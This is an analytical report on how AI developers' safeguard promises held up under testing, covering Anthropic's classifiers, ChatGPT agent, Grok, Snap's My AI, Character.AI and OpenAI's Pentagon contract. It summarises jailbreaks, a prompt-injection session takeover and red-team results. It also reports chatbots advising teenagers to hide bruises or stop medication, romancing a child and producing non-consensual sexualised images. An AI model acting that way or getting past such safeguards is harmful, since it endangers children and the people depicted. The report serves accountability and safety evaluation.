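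Anthropic had to define "robust" before it could judge whether its protections met the standard. It concluded that it could not set a numerical target because nobody can yet reliably quantify the risk. Instead, it required itself to identify the most likely routes from its model to a CBRN weapon and place significant obstacles along them. It acknowledges that others could read the standard more strictly. Anthropic wrote the requirement, interpreted it and judged that it had met it, then published a redacted version of its reasons.

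The evidence includes automated tests of the classifiers that Anthropic was preparing to release.

| What Anthropic ran past the classifiers | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions standing in for weapons knowledge | 64.6% |
| VCT, a public test of practical virology | 72.3% |
| Material from an internal trial about planning a biological attack | 100% |
| 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
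| Effective attacks saved from bounty testing of an early version | 98.3% |

The first two results are acceptable despite looking poor, because both public sets leave out the most dangerous questions and a good classifier should let much of their content through. The last result compares with 93.1% for the earlier system that had withstood the bounty. However, attackers had designed those prompts against an early version and had not yet adapted to the new one.

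Anthropic says less about how people fared against the final product. It says the classifiers it deployed were smaller than those in the public challenge and aimed at fewer false positives, and that they might be less robust as a result. At launch they covered only biological weapons, while all eight questions in the public challenge had been about chemical weapons. A bounty just before launch tested the new classifiers, but on Claude Sonnet 3.7. That bounty and other red-teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic says it had identified effective remedies. It does not report having the same attackers test the repaired system.

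The company put more emphasis on repairing safeguards quickly. It split about 16,000 prompts from the 2024 bounty by date and retrained a classifier on machine-made variations of the earlier half. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Producing the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. Retraining also raised the false positive rate on one set of advanced science questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

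Anthropic also forecast that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. That allows for as many as 36 to 73 days a year, a startling figure in a document arguing that the safeguards suffice. The forecast is more useful than a claim that the system is robust, because evidence from use could prove it wrong. Anthropic planned to watch public forums and black markets, and to keep a bounty open with rewards of up to $26,000, partly to test the forecast.

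### Government testers and the same classifiers

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had meanwhile been attacking several versions of the classifiers, including on Opus 4 before its release. Anthropic disclosed in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) that the two bodies had found universal jailbreaks, and that some of their discoveries came after deployment. Anthropic patched several weaknesses. It restructured the safeguard after one discovery, because patching that single attack would have left similar attacks possible.

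The testers had help that criminals would lack, including unguarded models, the classifiers' scores and documents describing how the defences worked. This help makes their success less alarming and the testing more productive. Anthropic's account omits how many hours each jailbreak took, so readers cannot tell whether the repairs made the testers' work harder. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the access it received, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, confirms CAISI's role, but both refer readers to the companies' own posts for the findings.

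In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank UK AISI, CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of a successor to the classifiers.

### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and read a user's connected files. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe biological harm, but it took precautions as if the model could. It added a two-stage check, with a fast classifier followed by a slower reasoning monitor, and a process for banning users. GPT-6 Astra later had the same kind of two-stage check.

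OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) contains results for each layer. The model alone answered safely 87.9% of the time on difficult prompts written by red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. On another deliberately hard set, the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of dangerous exchanges, and about a third of the exchanges it flagged were acceptable. OpenAI accepted more false positives so that the monitor would miss fewer dangerous exchanges. Neither result measures how often the whole product fails.

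Sixteen members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, all with doctorates relevant to biosafety, also attacked the layers together. They made 179 submissions, including some they thought safe but worth reviewing, and 16 of the submissions scored above the company's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI says that before launch it either fixed each of these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It does not say how many it fixed, which matters because only those cases are admitted failures.

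FAR.AI tested the safeguards for 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which let testers past some layers but not all. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, and that this monitoring could become a single point of failure. It still found the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than the other models it had tested comparably.

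UK AISI began by testing an older OpenAI model, o3, with an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds of attack and repair, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven and wrote in the launch-day system card that it would share the updated system with the institute for further testing. UK AISI had a chance to test some of the earlier repairs during those rounds, but the card contains no test results for the final set of repairs.

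A critic wrote in *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* that it was unclear how hard the next vulnerability would be to find after OpenAI had fixed the ones testers found. The fact that testers found seven doesn't show whether few remain or whether they only had time to find seven. It would be more useful to measure how long the same testers need to find another after the fixes.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) partly answers the criticism. UK AISI worked with OpenAI from May until GPT-5's release in August, meeting roughly weekly and submitting more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some reports led OpenAI to train its classifiers further, while others exposed product configuration mistakes that let harmful content through unchecked. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end, finding a universal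 attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have been banned first. UK AISI's testers could continue because OpenAI had turned off bans for them.

OpenAI tested the account bans separately by feeding two days of red-teaming traffic into its enforcement process. Staff reviewed and banned every active red-teamer's account. OpenAI also ran a trial in which contractors with scientific training outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on making dangerous biological agents. They could use only ordinary search engines for one quiz, and ChatGPT agent as well for the other. With ChatGPT agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% for one biological agent and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% for the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect and did not find one. But OpenAI assumes in its own threat model that an attacker would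 use the system for weeks or months, so a one-hour quiz is weak evidence of what such an attacker could do.

The most serious security finding outside biology came after the launch. CAISI had early access to the agent and later attacked the released product. It found two vulnerabilities that, in certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker take control, for a session, of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The full attack worked about half the time. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless. It reported the attack at once, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

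That attack included prompt injection, which OpenAI already knew the agent did not always resist. In one pre-launch test, the model by itself resisted 67% of attempts to make it fetch and leak private data, compared with 75% for a version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent. OpenAI added filters, restrictions on the agent's network access and requests for the user's confirmation. The company judged that these measures covered the weakness, but CAISI's success shows that they did not stop some attacks.

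### Products that arrived before their documents

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 (*Model Security & Safety Evaluation*, by the testing firm Promptfoo, 2025) without a safety report. The AI policy newsletter Transformer pointed out in *Google breaks its promises* that the word "safety" did not appear in Google's announcement. In *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) described the lack of a report as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

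The six-page model card, Google's name for a short system card, is dated 16 April, 22 days after the launch. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of CDT, a digital-rights group, called the documentation "meager". Google said any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments was inaccurate. It promised a fuller technical report once the Gemini 2.5 series was generally available, and it appears to have published one in late June.

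Another promise seems to have been short-lived. The opening of the April version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) announced regular reports on tests for dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". By its 9 May update, Google had replaced that sentence in the opening with a note that it might add evaluations to the cards from time to time. Google may have decided to publish the same results in another form, but readers waiting for the separate reports would have had no notice of the change.

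In August British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, of a breach of trust over the delay. Google replied that UK AISI and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). That may well be true, and a late document doesn't prove that the tests were late or missing. But customers couldn't check during those 22 days, and they had been using the model for three months by the time the longer report appeared. Google did better that autumn. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the last update to the Gemini 3 Pro card as 18 November 2025, the day that model launched.

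xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July with no system card and no published safety results. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called its handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic was similarly harsh, as Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported. Both men work for xAI's competitors. Their complaint was easy to verify, though, because anyone could look for the missing card.

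### Jailbreaks within days, and what they can show

NeuralTrust, a company that sells security products for AI systems, reported a jailbreak of Grok 4 two days after the model's release. In August, it reported a jailbreak of GPT-5 one day after that model came out.

Such announcements are good advertising for a security vendor, which chooses the attempts it publicises, but the claims can still be correct. They are limited because they mostly concerned lightly guarded subjects. NeuralTrust's main example in both cases was a crude incendiary weapon. Developers generally relied on refusal training and ordinary moderation for such topics, and kept their specialised classifiers for weapons that could kill very large numbers of people.

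The evidence from before and after GPT-5's release concerns different safeguards. UK AISI had spent months attacking the model's biological safeguards, and OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of testing on such safeguards across three campaigns. That work doesn't show whether GPT-5 would give instructions for a firebomb. NeuralTrust got those instructions within a day, but its example did not involve the biological classifiers, so it doesn't show that anyone could get past them. This is consistent with UK AISI's finding that the effort needed varies hugely with the type of request. For a school or shop offering a chatbot to the public, however, the lightly guarded topics may matter most.

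Counting successes across the two kinds of test would also mislead, because they define success differently. To win Anthropic's top prize, an entrant had to use one method to get detailed, correct answers to eight separate questions. A vendor can announce a jailbreak after a single bad answer, often without showing whether the answer would help anybody. Anthropic's prototype failed repeatedly in 2024 by the vendor's standard, since participants earned money for answers to individual questions. The public evidence about Grok 4 was too thin to establish success or failure by Anthropic's standard.

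A clean internal result also needs careful reading, because one group's failure to find an attack is weak evidence of what the next group will find. Testers spent thousands of hours on the 2024 prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but a two-person team beat a related system within a week of its opening to the public. The two contests differed in their questions, classifiers and prizes, so the results don't show that the later system was weaker. Attack methods also improve. By September 2025 government testers had built an automated system that produced a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers, and in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

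## 2023 to 2026: safeguards promised for children and for people shown in images

Between 2023 and 2026, several companies promised to protect children from harmful conversations, or real people from fake pictures of themselves, and then faced reports of harm from ordinary use. Unlike the people who attacked Anthropic's classifiers, a 14-year-old who talks to a chatbot every evening is usually not trying to break its safeguards. Someone who asks an image generator to undress a stranger in a photo may need only a plain request. The number of hours needed to find a jailbreak matters little in such cases, so a useful test has to copy the way people normally use the product, including how long they keep using it.

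Much of the evidence comes from adults who posed as children. Their tests can show that a safeguard fails on an account that gives a child's age, but not how often a real child gets a bad answer, because the adults chose what to ask.

### Snapchat's My AI

On 27 February 2023, Snap launched a chatbot called My AI for subscribers to Snapchat+, the paid tier of its messaging app Snapchat. My AI ran on OpenAI's GPT technology with instructions that Snap had added. Snap said in *Say Hi to My AI* (2023) that it had designed the bot to avoid "biased, incorrect, harmful, or misleading information". It also warned that people could trick My AI into saying almost anything, told them not to rely on it for advice, and apologised in advance for the bot's deficiencies. The warning left users, many of them children, to judge each answer for themselves.

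The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later examined how Snap had prepared. According to its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap began considering the feature in January 2023 and dated its first data protection impact assessment 24 February, three days before launch. UK law requires such an assessment before a company uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. Snap's first assessment rated harm to users aged 13 to 17 as probable and significant. It rated the risk remaining after Snap's safeguards as "high" and marked it "accepted". Three later versions repeated those entries.

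Snap sometimes tries new features on paying subscribers before releasing them more widely, which limits how many people see a fault. But during the My AI trial, about 35.5% of the feature's average daily users in the UK were aged 13 to 17. That age group made up about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily UK users, according to figures Snap supplied in May 2024. The trial therefore exposed a group younger than Snapchat's users overall to a feature that Snap had rated as riskier for teenagers.

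Problems emerged within two weeks. Bennet (2023), a US senator, wrote to Snap and four other companies that March, citing tests by the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler and by Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for safer technology. Colorado Public Radio's *Sen. Michael Bennet raises concerns about what chatbots may be saying* (2023) lists some of the examples in his letter, including tips on covering up bruises before a visit from child protection officers, and romantic advice to a tester posing as a 13-year-old girl who was about to meet a 31-year-old man. The testers lied about who they were, but a real child in either situation could have asked the same thing.

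In early April, Snap's *Early learnings from My AI and new safety enhancements* announced a new signal that used the birth date on the account, so that My AI would consider a user's age even if the user never mentioned it. The launch version evidently lacked this signal, although the app had many teenage users. Snap was also adding OpenAI's moderation technology and planned to suspend people who misused the bot. It said that in the coming weeks parents would be able to see whether and how often their teenagers used My AI, if both had joined Snapchat's Family Center.

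In the same post, Snap said it had reviewed My AI's answers and judged only 0.01% of them "non-conforming", meaning that they referred to things like violence, drugs or sexually explicit terms. But Snap also said that its users' most common topics included films, sports, games, pets and maths, and harmless conversations like these lower the overall failure rate. Suppose one conversation in a thousand concerns something dangerous, and the bot handles one in ten of those badly. The overall failure rate is then 0.01%, while a child with a serious problem faces a 10% chance of a bad answer. Snap's definition would also miss some of the worst answers, since advice on hiding bruises need not contain explicit words.

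Snap later told the public that 99.5% of My AI's responses conformed to its community guidelines, Fox News reported. Taken literally, that means 0.5% did not conform, fifty times the earlier share. The two figures may use different definitions, so the bot did not necessarily get worse. Parents can learn little from these percentages when the company doesn't publish how it counted.

On 19 April, about two weeks after announcing the repairs, Snap opened My AI to everyone in the UK as part of a general release. Engadget's *Snapchat is expanding ChatGPT-powered ‘My AI’ service to all users* noted that parents would get the Family Center feature "eventually". The bot therefore reached the wider public before one of its promised controls was available.

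Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested My AI again after Snap had added more controls. Its review, *My AI*, welcomed an option for parents to limit access and a "time-out" for abusive users. The nonprofit's testers had previously obtained advice about sex and about hiding alcohol on accounts that imitated underage users. They reported that they could still "easily recreate similar results" and that such answers were unlikely to trigger the safeguards. One reason may be that Snap, according to the ICO decision, checked OpenAI's output against a list of terms and showed an error message if it found one. Such a list can block a slur, but it can't easily separate good advice from bad when both use everyday words.

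The ICO's narrower inquiry concerned Snap's impact assessment for My AI. Snap at first declined to share it, calling it a "live document", and supplied full copies only after a formal demand. In October 2023 the regulator issued a preliminary notice that could have stopped Snap using British users' data for My AI. *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) set out the ICO's provisional view that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks before launch, particularly to children. Snap produced a fifth, much more detailed assessment on 22 November, almost nine months after launch, and the ICO found that this one complied with the law.

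Snap also told the ICO that the "high" rating for teenagers was a clerical error and should have been "medium". The regulator accepted a senior executive's signed witness statement to that effect, but observed that the mistake had gone uncorrected through four versions of a process Snap called rigorous. The ICO (2024) closed the case that May and called it "a warning shot for industry". Its decision covers how Snap assessed the use of personal data and includes no test of whether My AI now gives a 13-year-old safe answers, so Common Sense Media's finding and the ICO's approval can both be correct.

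In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) referred a complaint about My AI to the Department of Justice. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) mentions "allegedly resulting risks and harms to young users". The Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025) reported that the complaint was not public, and two commissioners opposed the referral. One of them, in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), called the meeting that approved it "farcical". Without the complaint or a ruling, outsiders have a further allegation but no new evidence to assess.

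### Character.AI

Unlike My AI, which was an extra feature in a messaging app, Character.AI's whole product is conversation with invented characters. These range from video-game heroes to imitations of celebrities, and users can create their own. The company advertises the product as "AI that feels alive". Safeguards on such a service have to work even when a user has grown attached to a character over weeks, and when a stranger wrote that character's personality.

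Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after extensive conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His family sued the company for wrongful death in October 2024, alleging that its product caused his death. On the same day, Character.AI introduced changes aimed at blocking sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The company was adding a basic protection for children to a service that children already used. Two senators later pressed Character.AI and its competitors Chai and Replika to keep their products from contributing to suicide or self-harm among young users, according to Senator Peter Welch's office.

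Researchers from two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, tested the chatbots by opening accounts as children. Yuen's *AI chatbots want to be friends — or more — with your kid* reports that one bot told the user to stop taking prescribed medicine and explained how to hide this from parents. Another, playing a 34-year-old art teacher, declared romantic feelings for a user posing as a 12-year-old pupil. Both groups campaign on the subject and had strong reason to publicise the worst exchanges. Even so, if a character can court a 12-year-old, the safeguard against sexual conversations with minors is failing to catch them at the start.

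In October 2025 Character.AI gave up trying to make open-ended chat safe for minors. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company would stop under-18s from having such chats with its characters by 25 November, and would limit them to two hours a day until then. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, called the ban a bold step and hoped others would follow. Character.AI also promised a separate service for under-18s by the same deadline, which gave its engineers less than a month to build it.

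A promise to remove a feature is much easier to check than a promise to improve a filter, because a tester can see whether an under-18 account still offers open-ended chat. It is harder to identify which users are under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the planned age checks the day after Character.AI announced the ban, although child-safety advocates praised it. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, tells parents that the ban has applied since 25 November and that teenagers still have a restricted service with a two-hour daily limit. Its guide reports no test of how many children get round the ban by giving a false age. In a fair test, researchers would open accounts with false birth dates, behave as teenagers do, and record how long the company takes to notice.

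Character.AI has since agreed to settle several of the lawsuits, so no court will rule in those cases on whether the earlier protections were adequate, and the rest of the industry won't have those rulings to learn from.

### ChatGPT and the long conversation

OpenAI said in its terms that ChatGPT was not for children under 13, but in the summer of 2025 a new user only had to enter a birth date showing they were at least 13. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online harm, opened an account for an invented 13-year-old and asked about alcohol. ChatGPT appeared to ignore both the birth date and other obvious signs of the user's age, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*.

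Education Week (2025) reported that in another of the group's case studies, ChatGPT gave harmful advice about self-harm within two minutes. It had also recommended crisis lines to the invented teenagers, so it would have passed a test that only checked whether it offered a helpline. The researchers got past some refusals with a simple excuse, so this was not purely ordinary use, but they needed far less effort than professional red-teamers, who spend weeks on a biological safeguard.

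That same August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They allege that over months of conversation ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. When the parents sued, the company acknowledged that, in general, its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges and can weaken in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented.

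A turn limit like the one Microsoft put on Bing suits a search engine, but it is harder to impose on a product that people use for schoolwork, advice and company. Cutting off a distressed teenager mid-conversation could also do harm. OpenAI therefore needed the safeguard to keep working throughout long conversations, and a developer can check this only by testing conversations as long as the ones its users have.

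Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, which works on mental health, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI using teenage accounts with the available protections switched on. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), published in November, found that the models often gave suitable, scripted replies when a user clearly stated their distress in a brief exchange. In longer conversations, which the researchers modelled on real teenage use, performance "degraded dramatically". The chatbots strayed from the subject and missed hints that a user had dropped along the way. The report also criticises the models for ending answers with another question, which keeps teenagers talking to the chatbot when it would be safer to refer them to a person.

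Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the companies had made necessary improvements in suicide prevention, but that the tests had revealed failures across conditions including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. In September, Torney had told a Senate committee that the products his organisation tested "actively encourage harmful behaviors" (Torney, 2025). The organisation advises against AI companions for anyone under 18, so it was not neutral on the subject. Its distinction between short and long conversations is still persuasive, because OpenAI had described the same weakness three months earlier and had no reason to exaggerate it.

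Two of the companies objected that the tests did not reflect their latest protections. Meta told Education Week that the work predated important updates for teenagers, and another company pointed to its crisis hotlines, break reminders and notifications for parents. Both replies may be accurate, but developers update chatbots so often that they can say this about almost any outside test. Only rerunning the same long conversations on the updated product would show whether the new protections work.

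OpenAI's new promises included parental controls, which it released at the end of September 2025. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The controls help families who set them up, but not teenagers who open a second account or whose parents don't know they have one at all.

Age prediction is meant to reach those teenagers by estimating from a person's behaviour whether they are under 18. OpenAI said that it would apply the under-18 settings when in doubt and let adults prove their age. The system's two possible mistakes have very different consequences. An adult wrongly treated as a child has to show identification, while a child wrongly treated as an adult loses the protection. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish between these mistakes. If nine users in ten were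 adults, a system that labelled everyone an adult would be 90% accurate but would protect no children.

The same system matters for OpenAI's planned "adult mode". In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations from December. OpenAI then postponed the feature into 2026, saying it wanted better age prediction first. Snap, by contrast, had opened My AI to everyone before a promised control was ready.

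Later tests suggest protections for teenagers remained uneven across the industry. In 2026, CNN and CCDH tested ten chatbots with simulated teenagers who talked about planning violence, and eight helped them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

### Sora 2 and the right to one's own face

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, on 30 September 2025, together with an app for sharing the videos. The company promised that living people would control their own likeness. Users could record themselves and decide who was allowed to put them in a video.

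The rule did not protect the dead in the same way. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his estate found disrespectful, and in mid-October OpenAI paused depictions of him. It also let representatives of recently deceased public figures ask for those figures to be excluded. More red-teaming of the consent filter might not have prevented this, because the rule it applied left out the dead.

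The actor Bryan Cranston's case was different because he was alive and had not agreed to appear. After his voice and likeness appeared in videos, he and OpenAI issued a joint statement in which the company said it had strengthened its guardrails. The statement included no figures on how often the new guardrails stopped such videos, so other actors had to trust that the changes worked.

### Grok's altered photographs

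Grok, xAI's chatbot, is built into Elon Musk's social network X. Just before Christmas 2025 it gained an "edit image" button that let users alter any picture on the platform, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*, a Romanian report based on reporting by the news agency AFP. Some people used it to remove the clothes from photographs of others without their consent. The people pictured need not have used Grok themselves, and could do nothing in advance to prevent this.

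Vergnolle (2026), citing CCDH, writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that users created and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. She also points out that X's three risk reports under the EU's platform law had never assessed Grok. xAI could have tested Grok privately, but outsiders would not have found an assessment in the reports where they would look for one.

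X's first public response put the responsibility on users. In early January it said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). The threat may deter some people, but it doesn't change the tool. On 7 January, *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported that Grok was still making sexualised images of famous women and minors.

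A week later X said it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing and would add further limits where such content was illegal. Officials generally welcomed the news, although the European Commission said it would assess the changes carefully. The Commission opened an investigation on 26 January.

Such an announcement needs a retest, and Reuters ran one. Nine of its reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported the findings on 3 February, and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the detailed results.

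| Reuters' test of the Grok chatbot | Prompts | Sexualised images produced |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 January 2026 | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27 to 28 January 2026 | 43 | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the first 45 cases where Grok produced the requested image, the reporters had told it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. The lower rate in the second round may reflect a fix, but samples this small could differ that much by chance. X and xAI did not say whether they had changed anything between the rounds. Across both rounds, Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times, but it described the request as inappropriate only seven times. The other times it gave no answer, showed an error message or drew somebody else, so not every failure was a sign of a working safeguard.

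The reporters gave identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. This shows that other developers had already built safeguards that could handle these requests. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their figures don't cover how Grok handled those requests.

Reuters also confirmed that X had fixed part of the problem. Grok's public account no longer produced the same flood of images, and the failures came from the separate chatbot. A reporter for The Verge likewise found that Grok would undress him in his own photos through its app, its website and the chat interface on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. The website did not require an account. X's promise had named "the Grok account", which readers could easily have taken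 to mean Grok as a whole.

By June the evidence was harder to interpret. WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) describes a review of hundreds of public links on Grok's website, dozens of which led to sexualised images or videos, some made without the subject's consent. The posts had no dates, so some may predate the restrictions. Even so, the company was hosting the material months after the scandal, and blocking new images does not remove the old ones.

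Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an inquiry into X in January 2026 but could not investigate images made in the standalone Grok service because of gaps in British law on chatbots. In an October update, Ofcom said that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had nevertheless restricted that service in January so that people could not generate or view images of real people in revealing clothes. Reuters was still obtaining such images from the chatbot at the end of January. The restriction may have worked only some of the time, or the company may have tightened it later, and Ofcom's update does not settle which happened.

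SpaceXAI has since also blocked pornographic images for people with UK internet addresses and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. Those changes depend on where the user appears to be, so a successful test in London would be little evidence of how the same product behaves in Ohio. Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law, and the European Commission's inquiry was still open in early December, when an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect. Ofcom says it will check X's figures on terrorist and hateful posts against its own tests. It promises to keep monitoring Grok's image restrictions but has not published a comparable retest of them.

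## February and March 2026: OpenAI's promise of safeguards for classified military use

In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the US military's classified networks and promised safeguards. The military uses these networks for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting, and the public sees neither the requests nor the answers. Reuters could retest Grok because anyone can open an account, but almost nobody can test OpenAI's safeguards on these networks.

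### The dispute and the deal

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The article draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained by suing the government.

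By February 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies' models on its classified networks without their usual restrictions. Officials argued that the military should be free to use commercial models in any way the law allows, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which cites a Reuters report. The same week, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which serves about 3 million people. The deal lifted many of OpenAI's usual restrictions, and the company said classified work would need a separate agreement.

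Anthropic's Claude was already running on classified networks through a partnership with the data company Palantir. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while defence officials insisted that it be available for "all lawful purposes". On Friday 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that afternoon that a deal with the Pentagon was emerging, and announced it a few hours later. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and a federal judge overturned the designation in August.

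Altman told staff that the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", meaning the layers of technical, policy and human controls between a model and its use. He also said that if the model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply.

### Three red lines and the contract behind them

The next day OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) set out three red lines. The military could not use the company's models to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, control autonomous weapons, or automate high-stakes decisions, as a "social credit" system would.

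The post also quotes contract terms that are looser than the red lines. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The system is barred from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and a similar condition applies to high-stakes decisions. If no law, regulation or department policy required human control of a particular weapon, the quoted clause would not prohibit an OpenAI model from directing it, but the red line would.

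OpenAI says the contract refers to relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The quoted wording supports this only in part. It gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 25 January 2023, but not for the "applicable DoD directives" on surveillance. *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samir Jain of CDT, a digital-rights group, said nothing OpenAI had released would prevent the Pentagon from changing its policies. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *All Lawful Use* likewise argues that contracts are not usually tied to the law as it stood when they were signed. The full text of the contract might settle the question, but The Intercept (2026) reported that neither side was releasing it.

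Jain also identified a gap in the law. American authorities can legally buy personal data from brokers, and an AI system could combine location records, finances and search histories into a detailed picture of somebody's life. The contract's first version restricted only the monitoring of "private information". According to Axios' *Scoop*, that would have left purchased data open to use.

By Monday 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on stronger wording but had not formally signed it. The new terms bar the department from intentionally using the system "for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and expressly cover commercially acquired data. Altman told staff that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, quotes Charlie Bullock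 of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the surveillance wording a significant improvement and noted that it did not address autonomous weapons.

The amendment closed the gap that Jain had described, at least for deliberate surveillance. It is less clear whether it covers Americans' data that turns up in a search aimed at foreigners. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, had raised this problem about the original deal. He pointed to Executive Order 12333, which lets intelligence agencies collect communications abroad even when they pick up some Americans' messages. An analyst who searches such a collection for a foreign target is not intentionally watching Americans, even if the search reveals information about them.

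OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use its services without a new agreement. This may be the easiest limit to enforce, because OpenAI can decline to serve an agency without interpreting anyone's prompts. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the company also had an active $3.5 million contract with the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch at the time, and that seeing the record requires a government login. That contract doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement about intelligence agencies, but it makes it harder for outsiders to know which agreements contain the red lines.

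### What existed when OpenAI signed

OpenAI presented the contract and the technical controls as parts of one system, but they were at very different stages.

| Means of enforcement | What OpenAI described | State at the end of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Limits on surveillance, weapons and automated decisions | Agreed, then amended within days |
| Cloud-only deployment | No models on "edge" devices such as drones | Agreed, for a deployment yet to begin |
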